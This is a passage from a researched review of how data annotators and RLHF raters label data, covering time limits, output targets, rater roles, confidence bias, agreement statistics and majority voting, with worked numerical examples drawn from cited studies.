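On crowdwork platforms, there may be no manager to ask. A client, called a requester, posts a task, strangers complete it for a small fee, and the requester sees only their answers. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 requesters, 38 of whom used the platforms for research and 14 for commercial products. Nearly all had used Amazon Mechanical Turk.

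Few of the requesters had received formal help in designing a task. Most had learned from colleagues, web searches, the platforms' documentation or YouTube, and only three had received direct support from a platform company. To estimate how long a task would take, 12 said they made a rough guess, nine had asked other members of their lab to try it, and three had run a formal pilot with workers. The pilots were meant to measure time, but they could also reveal that workers understood the task differently from the requester. A lab colleague is less likely to reveal this, because they probably share the requester's unstated assumptions.

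Most of the requesters had only a vague idea of who did their tasks, and many thought of the workers as the general public. They talked about good data when the labels were satisfactory, without wondering who had produced it, but blamed poor labels on bad workers who cheated or clicked at random to get paid. They therefore admitted only workers whose past requesters had approved at least 95%, 98% or 99% of their submissions, or who had completed a minimum number of tasks, which ranged from 50 to 1,000. They also monitored typing, looked for suspicious patterns of answers and inserted trick questions. One requester's checks were so difficult that workers called the requester an "evil genius".

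Some workers cheat by clicking at random, and requesters have good reason to screen them out. But an honest worker who reads an unclear instruction differently from the requester can give the same wrong answers as a careless one. Removing that worker doesn't fix the instruction. The workers who remain are those who happened to read it as the requester did, so their labels agree more and the instruction looks clearer than it is. A minimum completion time can also exclude good workers, since someone who draws boxes around objects all day will be much faster than the requester who set the limit.

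Nobody compared the requesters' accounts with the labels or the instructions, so the interviews do not show how often requesters mistook workers' confusion for cheating. Students on a graduate methods course did most of the interviews, partly through their own professional networks, and all the requesters worked in the United States. Still, 52 people described how they dealt with bad labels, and nearly all the methods Rothschild and colleagues list are ways of selecting or checking workers.

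### Imposed categories and the annotator's own standpoint

Some researchers also trace biased labels to the annotators' personal prejudices. Miceli and colleagues argued instead that annotators' opinions had little effect on the labels because the client's categories, the briefings and the quality checks left little room for them. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2021) extends the argument to research on datasets in general. It argues that the word "bias" directs attention to faults in the data and away from the companies and market pressures that shaped the data, but it calls for researchers who study bias and those who study power to work together.

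Other researchers give more weight to positionality, meaning the way a person's social position and experience affect what they notice and how they judge it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) compares crowdwork platforms to factories that paid by the piece and treated workers as interchangeable. But people who label hate speech have different values, which affect what they count as hateful. If nobody records who the labellers were, a model learns those values without its developers knowing whose they are. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) supports this with interviews and observations of freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms, who collected and labelled images of people by characteristics such as demographic group and clothing. The workers' positions influenced their decisions, and social biases entered the data when clients' instructions did not explicitly address this influence.

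Both explanations apply to the face project. The client supplied the list of seven ethnicities, and any team would have had to use it. The annotator chose the five keywords and found the right ones "pretty obvious" in most cases, but someone from another background might have found different ones equally obvious. Hiring a more varied team could therefore have changed the keywords, which rewriting the list would not have done.

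A researcher could find out which influence is stronger in a given task by giving the same guidelines to groups with different backgrounds, and different guidelines to similar groups, and seeing which change alters the labels more. Neither team of fieldworkers did this, and each worked where its own explanation was likely to look strong. Miceli and colleagues deliberately chose firms with a clear hierarchy, partly because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there, and they say that their results are bound to that setting. The other team studied labels for human identity, where an annotator's background is especially likely to matter, and would probably matter more than it does in labelling scratches on a car door.

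If annotators' standpoints cause most trouble where the instructions don't cover them, both accounts still make the client responsible for writing the instructions. A client can decide which cases need a fixed rule and which need people with particular experience, and say so.

### Whose judgement a chatbot rater should give

The petrol-station problem also affects people who rate chatbot answers for RLHF, whose instructions rely on words such as "helpful" and "harmful" that leave much more room for interpretation than "door" or "tyre". Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make clear what they want from a rater's judgement, and distinguishes three possibilities. Under the extension model, raters should answer as the developers would. Under the evidence model, raters help to establish something that does not depend on the developers' opinion, such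 as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Under the authority model, raters represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

Suppose a chatbot quotes a song that contains a swear word. Seven out of ten raters consider the answer harmless, three consider it harmful, and the developers agree with the three. Under the extension model, the seven have made a mistake and the developers should correct them. If the ratings are evidence of public opinion, they suggest that about 30% of people would object, and the developers' own view is irrelevant. Under the authority model, the developers should accept the result even though they dislike it, provided the raters are a representative group and voting is the agreed procedure. The labels are the same in all three cases, but they are misspecified only if they depart from the goal the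 raters were supposed to express.

Coyne works out what each role implies for how developers word the question, choose raters and check the work. The example wordings in the table paraphrase Coyne's.

| Role of the rater | Suitable question | Suitable raters | Should developers check ratings against their own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developers | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who tend to agree with the developers | Yes |
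| Evidence about facts | From what you know, is this answer true? | People with relevant knowledge | Only if the developers' answers are reliable |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | No |
| Authority | Should the system be allowed to give this answer? | A random, representative group | No |

Two papers from 2022 show how differently developers have treated their raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their model, InstructGPT, to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and used agreement with their own judgements to select raters, with a soft threshold of 75%. Anthropic's researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.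 They chose people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes OpenAI's approach as extension and Anthropic's as evidence.

Neither company kept strictly to one role. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear by whose standard. Raters could have tried to apply company policy, their own values or the public's. If raters apply different standards, the reward model fits all their choices as though they had answered the same question. Coyne calls this fragmentation. Anthropic kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which probably made the raters' judgements less independent of the company's.

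Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree, but Coyne relied on published papers and did not interview any raters. Chatbot raters may also try to guess what the developer wants, as annotators in the petrol-station project did with their client when they were free to choose their own categories. If so, a developer who asks for independent judgements will get predictions of its own wishes instead. High agreement between raters would not rule this out.

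Coyne recommends having different people judge different qualities of the chatbot's responses. Developers could decide on tone themselves, ask people with medical knowledge about doses, consult a sample of the community about offensiveness, and let a representative group decide how to handle political controversies. For the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, raters with pharmaceutical knowledge would judge accuracy, and a friendly tone could no longer lead them to overlook a dangerous mistake.

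Somebody would still have to combine the scores. Say the short, correct answer gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for tone, while the long, wrong one gets 1 for accuracy and 9 for tone. If tone has a weight of w and accuracy the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

correct answer: 9(1 − w) + 5w = 9 − 4w
wrong answer: 1(1 − w) + 9w = 1 + 8w.

The wrong answer wins if w is more than two-thirds. Coyne accepts that separate ratings do not solve this problem, but replies that any single reward already contains such weights. With separate scores, a developer must at least choose the weights openly, whereas a rater who compares whole answers applies weights that nobody sees.

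### Paying annotators to find ambiguities

Some organisations improve guidelines by trying them out. At the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, trusted annotators label a small batch, discuss the cases they disagreed on, revise the guidelines and repeat the process. This takes time and requires annotators who can talk to each other. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) presents a cheaper, three-stage version for crowdwork platforms. Workers first read the draft instructions and search the web for images that would be hard to label under them, adding a short tag that names the difficulty. The requester then picks some of these examples and decides how to label them. Finally, other workers label the real data with those decisions added to the instructions. The workers in the first stage are paid to raise doubts, so they don't have to worry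 that doing so might annoy the requester.

The researchers tried this with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Workers found difficulties the researchers had not foreseen. One worker submitted a picture of a chihuahua with the tag "toy dog". The researchers learned from this that the term refers to small breeds as well as children's toys. Another worker sent a picture of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

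Workers who could see earlier submissions produced 14 valid submissions out of 15, while those who searched alone produced nine out of 15. But the first group found five useful kinds of ambiguity and the second found four, so the evidence that collaboration helps workers find more of what a requester needs is weak.

To test the effect on labels, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions and gave each two alternative meanings. Nine workers labelled each image, and a label counted as correct if it matched the meaning the researchers intended. The table compares instructions with no examples, with randomly chosen examples, and with tags for the ambiguous cases.

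| Question | What the requester meant | No examples | Random examples | Tags for ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Real dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals easily confused with dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and other objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
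| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Average accuracy over the six tasks was 72% without examples, 78% with random examples and 89% with tags. It was 86% with the ambiguous images alone and 89% with both images and tags, so the tags were at least as useful as the images. The gains were largest where the requester's meaning was furthest from the workers' first guess. In two of the tasks, workers shown random examples labelled only about 42% of the ambiguous images correctly, so majority voting among nine people tended to produce the wrong label.

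The researchers misjudged how intuitive one of these tasks was. They introduced "animals easily confused with dogs" as the more intuitive meaning of "fake dog", but it produced the lowest accuracy, and later in the paper they list it among the less intuitive tasks. A client who writes guidelines likewise cannot reliably tell by rereading them which parts will confuse other people.

Clarifying one case can also clarify similar ones. In the task that counted wolves as dogs, workers who saw a robot dog marked as wrong also rejected stuffed toys, which their instructions did not mention. Accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100%. But on ambiguous images unlike any of the examples, accuracy was 80% with tags and 89% without examples. The difference is only a few labels, but the result gives no sign that the method helps with ambiguities nobody has thought of.

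These results probably exaggerate what a client would gain. The researchers filled the test set of 40 images with difficult cases, some of them found through the same kind of search that supplied the clarifying examples. Ordinary data would contain fewer such cases. The experiment also assumes that the requester knows the right answer once somebody points out the problem. This is more plausible for dogs than for ethnicity, where the client's whole list may be wrong. In the task that included wolves, the imagined requester wanted to train a model to avoid animals. Telling workers this might have settled many cases at once, but the researchers did not test it. The Sofia annotators who drew polygons around scratches also lacked this kind of information.

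### Recording who made the decisions

Better examples help the people who label the data, but anyone who uses the data later will still not know how the categories came about. At both firms Miceli and colleagues visited, most decisions about labels were not written down. Several layers of staff had usually taken part in them, so it was also hard to say who was responsible.

The researchers propose that a dataset's documentation should cover people as well as procedures, including whose product the labels serve, whose thinking shaped the categories, who resolved disagreements and who decided whether labels were correct. They want clients to help by keeping their instructions and a record of how they handled ambiguous cases. With such documentation, later users of the petrol-station footage would know that the labelling team had invented the SUV category without knowing what the counts were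 for. Users of the face photographs would know that the ethnicities came from the client's email and that nobody had discussed them.

Annotators would have to contribute to the documentation as well. Rothschild and colleagues point out that documentation schemes usually rely on the requester, although the workers know the data best. A requester who never learned that an instruction was confusing cannot record the confusion, and neither can a labelling manager like Ali, who received no questions.

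Miceli and colleagues argue that clients should accept the extra work because records make it easier to settle disputes with a supplier, help a company comply with laws that require it to explain automated decisions, and preserve knowledge that would otherwise leave with the staff. They did not test the proposal, so its effect on label quality is unknown. They expect companies to object to the time it takes and to treat some of the information as trade secrets. The client with the damaged cars had already asked the researchers not to publish its labels, which it considered a strategic advantage. Keeping the record confidential between client and labelling firm would avoid that objection, but outsiders could not then use it to find out what a model learned from the data.

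## Labelling under time limits and output targets

Clear guidelines improve labels only if annotators have time to follow them. Suppose a chatbot rater has to read a 100-word prompt and two 500-word answers, then choose the more accurate answer. At 240 words a minute, the reading takes about 4.6 minutes. If the answers contain four claims worth checking, looking them up at two minutes each adds eight minutes, for a total of about 12.6.

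In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, a former worker for the AI-training company Outlier describes projects with an average turnaround of five minutes per task. Some of the tasks involved reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. In the example, a rater with five minutes would have 25 seconds left after reading, which is too little to look up even one of the four claims. Skimming at 400 words a minute would leave time to check one. If one of the four is false, the rater would have a one-in-four chance of picking it. Because the five minutes is an average, raters can finish short tasks quickly and spend longer on long ones, but that doesn't help if most of the tasks are long.

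### How a shortage of time can distort labels

A rater who cannot check the claims in the answers still has to choose between them. They can see at a glance which answer is longer, reads more smoothly or sounds more certain. If they choose on that basis, training will reward length, fluency and confidence.

Such choices can do more damage than guesses. Suppose that half of the raters check the claims, and 90% of those who check prefer the correct answer. If the other half toss a coin, the correct answer wins 70% of comparisons. Under the standard formula for fitting a reward model, it then scores about 0.85 points higher than the wrong answer, a smaller gap than if every rater had checked. If the other half instead always choose the more confident answer, and that answer is wrong, the correct answer wins only 45% of comparisons and scores 0.2 points lower than the wrong one.

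The evidence for this mechanism comes from separate studies. Fieldworkers have watched annotators work to targets and skip difficult items, and annotators have told interviewers that they rush. Experimenters have shown that raters miss more errors in confident answers. The claim that shorter time limits make raters rely more on an answer's confidence is an inference, because the experimenters did not vary the time limit and the fieldworkers did not measure what the raters relied on.

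### Counting tasks and errors at two Indian centres

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest observation of output targets in use. Between June and August 2022, Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours at two outsourcing centres in smaller Indian cities and towns, sitting beside annotators and attending their training sessions and meetings. She talked with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers as they worked, and the team also conducted nine longer interviews. Senior managers helped choose the five projects she followed, so the sample may leave out work the company preferred not to show.

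In almost every project, annotators entered the number of tasks they had finished each hour in a shared tracker. Team leads typically announced the end of the hour, and in one case said annotators could go to lunch only if they had completed 25 tasks. Work arrived less predictably in a project that supported shops without checkouts, so the centre measured average handling time instead and sent team leads a daily report with the figures in green or red. Whenever a quality checker changed an annotator's answer, the centre recorded the original as an error. Managers rated each annotator from 1 to 4 based on speed, accuracy and a "goodwill" score, which covered matters such as flexibility and unplanned leave.

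These counts affected which items received labels. An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two products matched, but neither she nor her colleagues were sure whether one was a film or a video game. One colleague, Ram, advised her to skip the task because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture.

Skipping ambiguous items can raise an annotator's measured accuracy without improving any labels. Suppose 10% of items are ambiguous, and an annotator correctly labels 99% of the clear items but only 60% of the ambiguous ones. Their accuracy is 95.1% if they label everything and 99% if they skip the ambiguous items. If nobody else labels the skipped items, the model never learns from the ambiguous products, which were the reason the client needed human annotators. A test set made in the same way would not reveal this gap.

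The counts also left out cooperation. Annotators often turned their screens towards a neighbour to ask what a blurry image showed. Three or four of them worked together to verify one shopping bill, following an adult and three children who were taking things off the shelves. The tracker credited each task to one person, so time spent helping did not raise the others' totals.

The centres set targets by having annotators try a new kind of task for about an hour and proposing their average hourly output to the client. On a mapping project, the annotators managed 50 tasks an hour, but the client expected 60 to 70. At 70 an hour, they would have 51 seconds for each task instead of 72. Even 50 an hour may be too high for a whole day, since a one-hour trial does not show how tired people become. Managers pushed back, but they also hoped to win more work from the same clients.

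### Targets that rise when annotators meet them

In interviews for *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), annotators elsewhere in India described similar pressure. Between December 2020 and July 2021, the researchers, all at Google, spoke by video with 25 annotators in India, ten people who managed annotation in several countries, and twelve practitioners who used labelled data. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for self-driving cars.

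Companies commonly set the daily target at the average output of a team, or of three annotators (one fast, one typical and one slow), so some people were bound to struggle. Once most annotators could reach the target, companies raised it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 40, 50 and finally 65, which cut the time per image over an eight-hour day from 16 minutes to just over seven. Quality checkers had to review 250 images a day, which left less than two minutes for each.

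Annotators get faster with practice, and one of those interviewed had greatly increased his output by working out the software's keyboard shortcuts. But annotators had the same target for semantic segmentation, in which they assign every pixel to an object, as for much quicker techniques. They had to correct rejected images on top of the day's target, which gave them good reason to avoid mistakes a checker would notice, but less reason to avoid those a checker with two minutes would probably miss.

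Some companies skipped project training to impress clients with their speed, especially when they added workers halfway through a project. The new workers learned by sitting beside someone experienced. Time pressure also made managers suspicious of useful objections. One client rejected a set of labels because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. An annotator pointed out that the distinction didn't matter where a fence kept the car away from both. His superiors attributed the suggestion to laziness. It would have saved him work, but it was also a reasonable point about which distinctions the model needed.

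### Timers, training and pay in language-model work

The American report covers people who rate chatbot answers and search results, among other tasks. It is by AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They use the results to argue for new laws and union bargaining, and they recruited through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The percentages may therefore not hold for American data workers in general.

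Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week. A worker for the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for only five. Under the same rule, at the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, the rater in the reading example would earn $1.25 for the comparison, which is less than $6 an hour if it took 12.6 minutes.

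Many workers also felt unprepared, with 46% saying they were given tasks without adequate training at least several times a week. According to the summary, 87% regularly received such tasks, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", so it is less informative. Only 14% found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Workers who don't know what counts as a good rating may concentrate on the timer, which they can still see. An Outlier worker with expertise in business could appeal when a non-specialist marked down their answer, but managers often advised people in that position to raise their average by doing more tasks.

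Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. It then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. One rater saw a chatbot recommend ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and knew the advice was wrong. A rater without that knowledge could still judge whether the answer was clear and polite, and might rate it highly. Rating answers without understanding them adds misleading labels, though skipping them leaves gaps in the data. A client could reduce both problems by recording why a rater could not judge an answer and sending the answer to someone who can.

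### Confidence as a substitute for checking

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what raters overlook. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in AI-written texts and another to rate the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

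In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a subset of the answers. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

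Carelessness does not easily explain these results. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to the wrong question, and raters scored these answers below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time. The raters were reading the answers but did not, or could not, check the facts. More time might have helped, but it might have made little difference to raters who trusted a confident answer and saw no need to look anything up.

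Some quick cues are useful. When the researchers checked the answers, they found fewer factual errors in those with more complex language, so a hurried rater who trusted such language would have done better than by guessing. That advantage may disappear once training rewards complex language directly, because a model can learn to use long words without getting more facts right.

The evidence that training rewards confidence is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may seem more assertive because they are good. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models also differed in other ways.

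Annotators can work quickly and still label well. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), annotators completed all three types of task faster as they gained experience, while the quality of their labels for summaries improved. A short completion time alone doesn't show whether an annotator has learned the guidelines or stopped following them.

### Annotators who use AI

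A rater can also save time by asking a chatbot which answer is better. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September, reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that many had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three, confirmed that it removes people who use AI for their tasks. Cox does not say how common the practice is. An earlier article by Harrison Dupré, *People Are Using AI to Automate Responses to Site That Pays Them*, reported that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were also using AI for their tasks.

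It is unclear how much time limits contribute to workers' use of AI. A contractor who admitted using AI told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and took no joy in the work, but did not mention a timer. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic, described a more direct connection. He told the media outlet More Perfect Union that raters had instructions to ask Gemini, Google's model, about things they did not know. He said that researching these things themselves could take up to an hour, but the company wanted them to finish in five minutes.

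When raters consult an AI model, their labels stop being independent human evidence. If Gemini wrongly states that ibuprofen never interacts with blood-pressure tablets, a rater who consults it will approve an answer with the same mistake, and training will reinforce it. Raters who consult the same model will also tend to agree with each other, which makes the label look more trustworthy. Developers sometimes choose to use AI feedback, but they then know which model produced the labels and can test it.

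OpenAI's contractors also include reviewers who check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion. Experienced raters who work quickly could therefore be suspected, while someone using a chatbot could avoid suspicion by waiting before they submit. One document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and not to explain to people why they are suspected. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A time limit would not catch that either, because both take only a moment.

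### Reasons for limiting time

Clients have good reasons to limit how long annotators take. At $15 an hour, the full check in the reading example costs $3.15, compared with $1.25 for five minutes. A budget of $125,000 buys 100,000 quick comparisons or just under 40,000 careful ones. The larger set is better if hurried raters make only a few random slips, but not if they all rely on the same misleading cue. Five minutes may be enough for a question about tone, which requires no research.

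Hourly counts can help managers notice problems. At the Indian centres, a low count could reveal a faulty tool or an annotator who was unsure about the guidelines. A junior team lead also used the tracker to spot people who fell behind in the morning, because they tended to make more mistakes when they rushed in the afternoon, partly to meet the target.

Time limits also protect clients from paying for work that nobody has done. When raters work from home, an employer cannot easily tell whether they spent an hour on research or just left the task open in a browser. A cap on paid time limits the loss, but it also applies to raters who need the time for research, such as looking up a drug interaction.

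### Whether better pay or contracts would help

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that better working conditions would improve AI systems. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, who are researchers rather than campaigners, also call for an end to punitive counting, partly to improve data quality. Neither study compared labels made under better and worse conditions. Wang and colleagues found that annotators who consistently met their targets received praise but no bonus, and managers told them that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. Higher pay might keep annotators long enough to become both fast and accurate, but these interviews cannot show whether it would.

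Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, approach the question mathematically. In their model, an annotator judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The company cannot observe η directly, so it shows the annotator some comparisons twice and bases their pay on how often they give the same answer. Careful annotators sometimes change their minds too, which the model represents with a number δ between 0 and 1. The chance of two matching answers is

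1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, someone who is careful 95% of the time gives matching answers to about 93% of the repeated comparisons, and someone who is careful 60% of the time to 77%. The company can give a fixed bonus to everyone whose consistency is above a threshold, or raise pay steadily with consistency. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of repeated comparisons grows, both schemes approach the result the company would get if it could observe care directly, but steadily rising pay does so faster. Going from 100 repeated comparisons to 1,000 cuts the remaining loss relative to that result to roughly a tenth with rising pay and roughly a quarter with a fixed bonus.

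The researchers used real preference data in their analysis but did not test the contracts on paid annotators. Their results also depend heavily on the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. A hurried rater who always picks the more confident answer will make the same choice when the comparison is repeated, and so will score 100% for consistency and earn more than the careful rater. To avoid rewarding this habit, the company would need to include test comparisons in which it knows the more confident answer is wrong.

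Even then, the bonus has to outweigh the earnings the rater loses by checking. In the reading example, a full check takes 7.6 minutes beyond the five the company pays for, and the rater could earn about $1.90 in those extra minutes. Suppose the company tests one comparison in twenty, and checking raises the rater's chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 95%. The rater doesn't know which comparisons are tests, so checking pays off only if the bonus for each correct test answer exceeds 1.90 / (0.05 × 0.45), or about $84. If the company also paid for the extra minutes, the rater would lose no earnings by checking, and a much smaller bonus could be enough.

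## Checking labels and settling disagreement

A bonus for correct test answers works only if the company knows the correct answers, and for most of its data it doesn't, or it wouldn't need to pay for labels. Teams therefore check labels indirectly. They mix in items with known answers, have reviewers check part of the work, measure how often annotators agree, remove annotators who often disagree with the others, and merge the remaining labels by vote. Not every team does all of this. Of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed, eight looked through a sample of labels, seven calculated agreement and four compared labels with an answer key. All these checks compare a label with somebody else's judgement, so a wrong label can pass if it matches that judgement.

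### Test items and reviewers

Items with known answers are often called gold labels. An expert or a member of the client's team labels a small set of items, and annotators then label the same items, mixed unmarked into their ordinary work. This is a good way to catch people who click at random, but the answer key depends on how its writer understood the guidelines. Suppose a test for the petrol-station project contains 20 vehicles, and the writer labelled three SUVs as cars although the client wants them separate. An annotator who labels all 20 as the client wants scores 85% and fails a 90% pass mark, while one who shares the writer's mistake scores 100%.

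Two people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues stressed that test items must represent the whole concept, because an unrepresentative set misses the same problems every time. An answer key is easiest to write for clear cases, but these reveal little about how annotators handle difficult ones.

Reviewers can check any item, with or without a key, though at the firms in Sofia and Buenos Aires quality meant doing what the client expects. Reviewers usually see the label they are checking. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Consensus Trap* that people who check machine-made labels tend to confirm any plausible suggestion, since disagreeing takes more work. If reviewers treat a colleague's label the same way, a low correction rate could mean that the labels are good or that the reviewers accept too much. A team could find out which by having reviewers label some items before they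 see the existing label.

### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who toss coins over a yes-or-no question will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their overall proportion of each label. If both mark half of all replies as harmful, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If they actually agree on 90% of replies, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

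Kappa is calculated from the annotators' labels alone, so it would still be 0.8 if both annotators marked every reply that mentions a drug dose as harmful when the client wanted only dangerous doses marked. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each annotator marks only 5% of replies as harmful and they never mark the same reply, they still agree on 90% of replies, but chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is about −0.05.

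Researchers have published at least 22 agreement statistics but have not settled on a threshold for a good score. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement did not prove labels correct, but many felt they needed it for others to accept their data. One described a gap between what is publishable and "what we actually all should be doing".

Trying to increase agreement between labellers can change what a team measures. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as claims that a woman had wanted sex. Speakers kept interrupting each other, so it was unclear whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer passages because this would increase agreement. But a claim that a lawyer repeated several times in one passage then counted only once, so the labels no longer recorded the repetition, which the interviewee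 believed makes such claims more persuasive.

### Removing annotators and taking a vote

Agreement also rises when dissenters leave, even if nobody has learned anything new about the item being labelled. If six of ten annotators call a reply harmless and four call it harmful, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 47%. If two of the four dissenters leave, 16 of the remaining 28 pairs agree, or 57%. If all four leave, agreement is 100%.

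Some teams use statistical models, such as one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, to estimate each annotator's error rate and give more weight to reliable people. Without an answer key, the estimate depends on how closely each person's labels match everyone else's. This works well if there is a right answer and most annotators usually find it, but not if most of them make the same mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated all low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of people. Widespread disagreement more often comes from the instructions or the items.

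Voting then reduces the remaining labels to one. If 40% of people find a reply harmful, the chance that at least three members of a random panel of five will do so is

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The panel therefore calls the reply harmful about 32% of the time, and neither label records the split. If 1,000 replies all divided people this way, panels would label about 317 harmful and 683 harmless. A model would then train on a distinction that reflects only who happened to be on each panel.

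A larger panel makes the label more stable. The chance of a harmful verdict falls to about 15% with 25 people and about 2% with 101. With 101 people the label is highly reliable, but it still leaves out the 40% who object.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, which a larger panel would not correct. For example, suppose 60% of rested raters but only 40% of strained raters prefer the more measured of two answers. If strained raters supply 70% of the labels, the measured answer wins 46% of comparisons (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%), however many labels the company buys. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs in RLHF data.

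### Disagreement as noise or as information

*The Consensus Trap* reviews research on how teams choose annotators and combine their labels. Munir and colleagues started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and analysed 346 of them. They criticise what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which researchers treat annotators as faulty instruments for reading a single true value. They argue that questions such as whether a comment is toxic may have no such value, and that a majority vote on them replaces the views of smaller groups with those of the largest one.

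In "jury learning", developers choose the demographic make-up of a panel and predict how it would judge a comment. Changing the panel's make-up altered 14% of toxicity classifications and left the rest unchanged.

Clearer instructions can raise agreement, as they probably did when workers learned what a requester meant by "toy dog", so Munir and colleagues go too far when they write that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. The review covers only these seven conferences, not practitioners' own publications, so it is a better guide to the academic criticism than to how companies usually work.

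In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang asked practitioners about annotator diversity through 16 interviews and a survey of 44 people. The practitioners had nuanced ideas about it but rarely designed their data collection around it. They tended to treat diversity as a source of bias to correct, and described operational barriers such as not being able to see how annotators were hired. A team that doesn't know who its annotators are can't tell whether the ones it removes for disagreeing have something in common.

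### Whether ratings reflect settled preferences

Keeping minority labels makes most sense if they express real views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some had no opinion but answered anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Other respondents form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

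Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether a rating reflects a stable preference.

| Check | What the annotator rates | What inconsistent ratings may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item on different occasions | No real preference |
| Framing | Two wordings of the same request | A preference constructed from the wording |
| Order | The same two answers in opposite orders | Little effort, or a habit of favouring one position |
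| Cross-item | Several items that involve the same value | No coherent or settled view |

Most RLHF datasets cannot support such checks because their raters seldom score the same item twice. The researchers chose two that partly can. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, including some repeated exchanges. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues selected these prompts, mostly borderline ones, from 62,612 they had generated with a language model, so disagreement is probably more common than in ordinary data.

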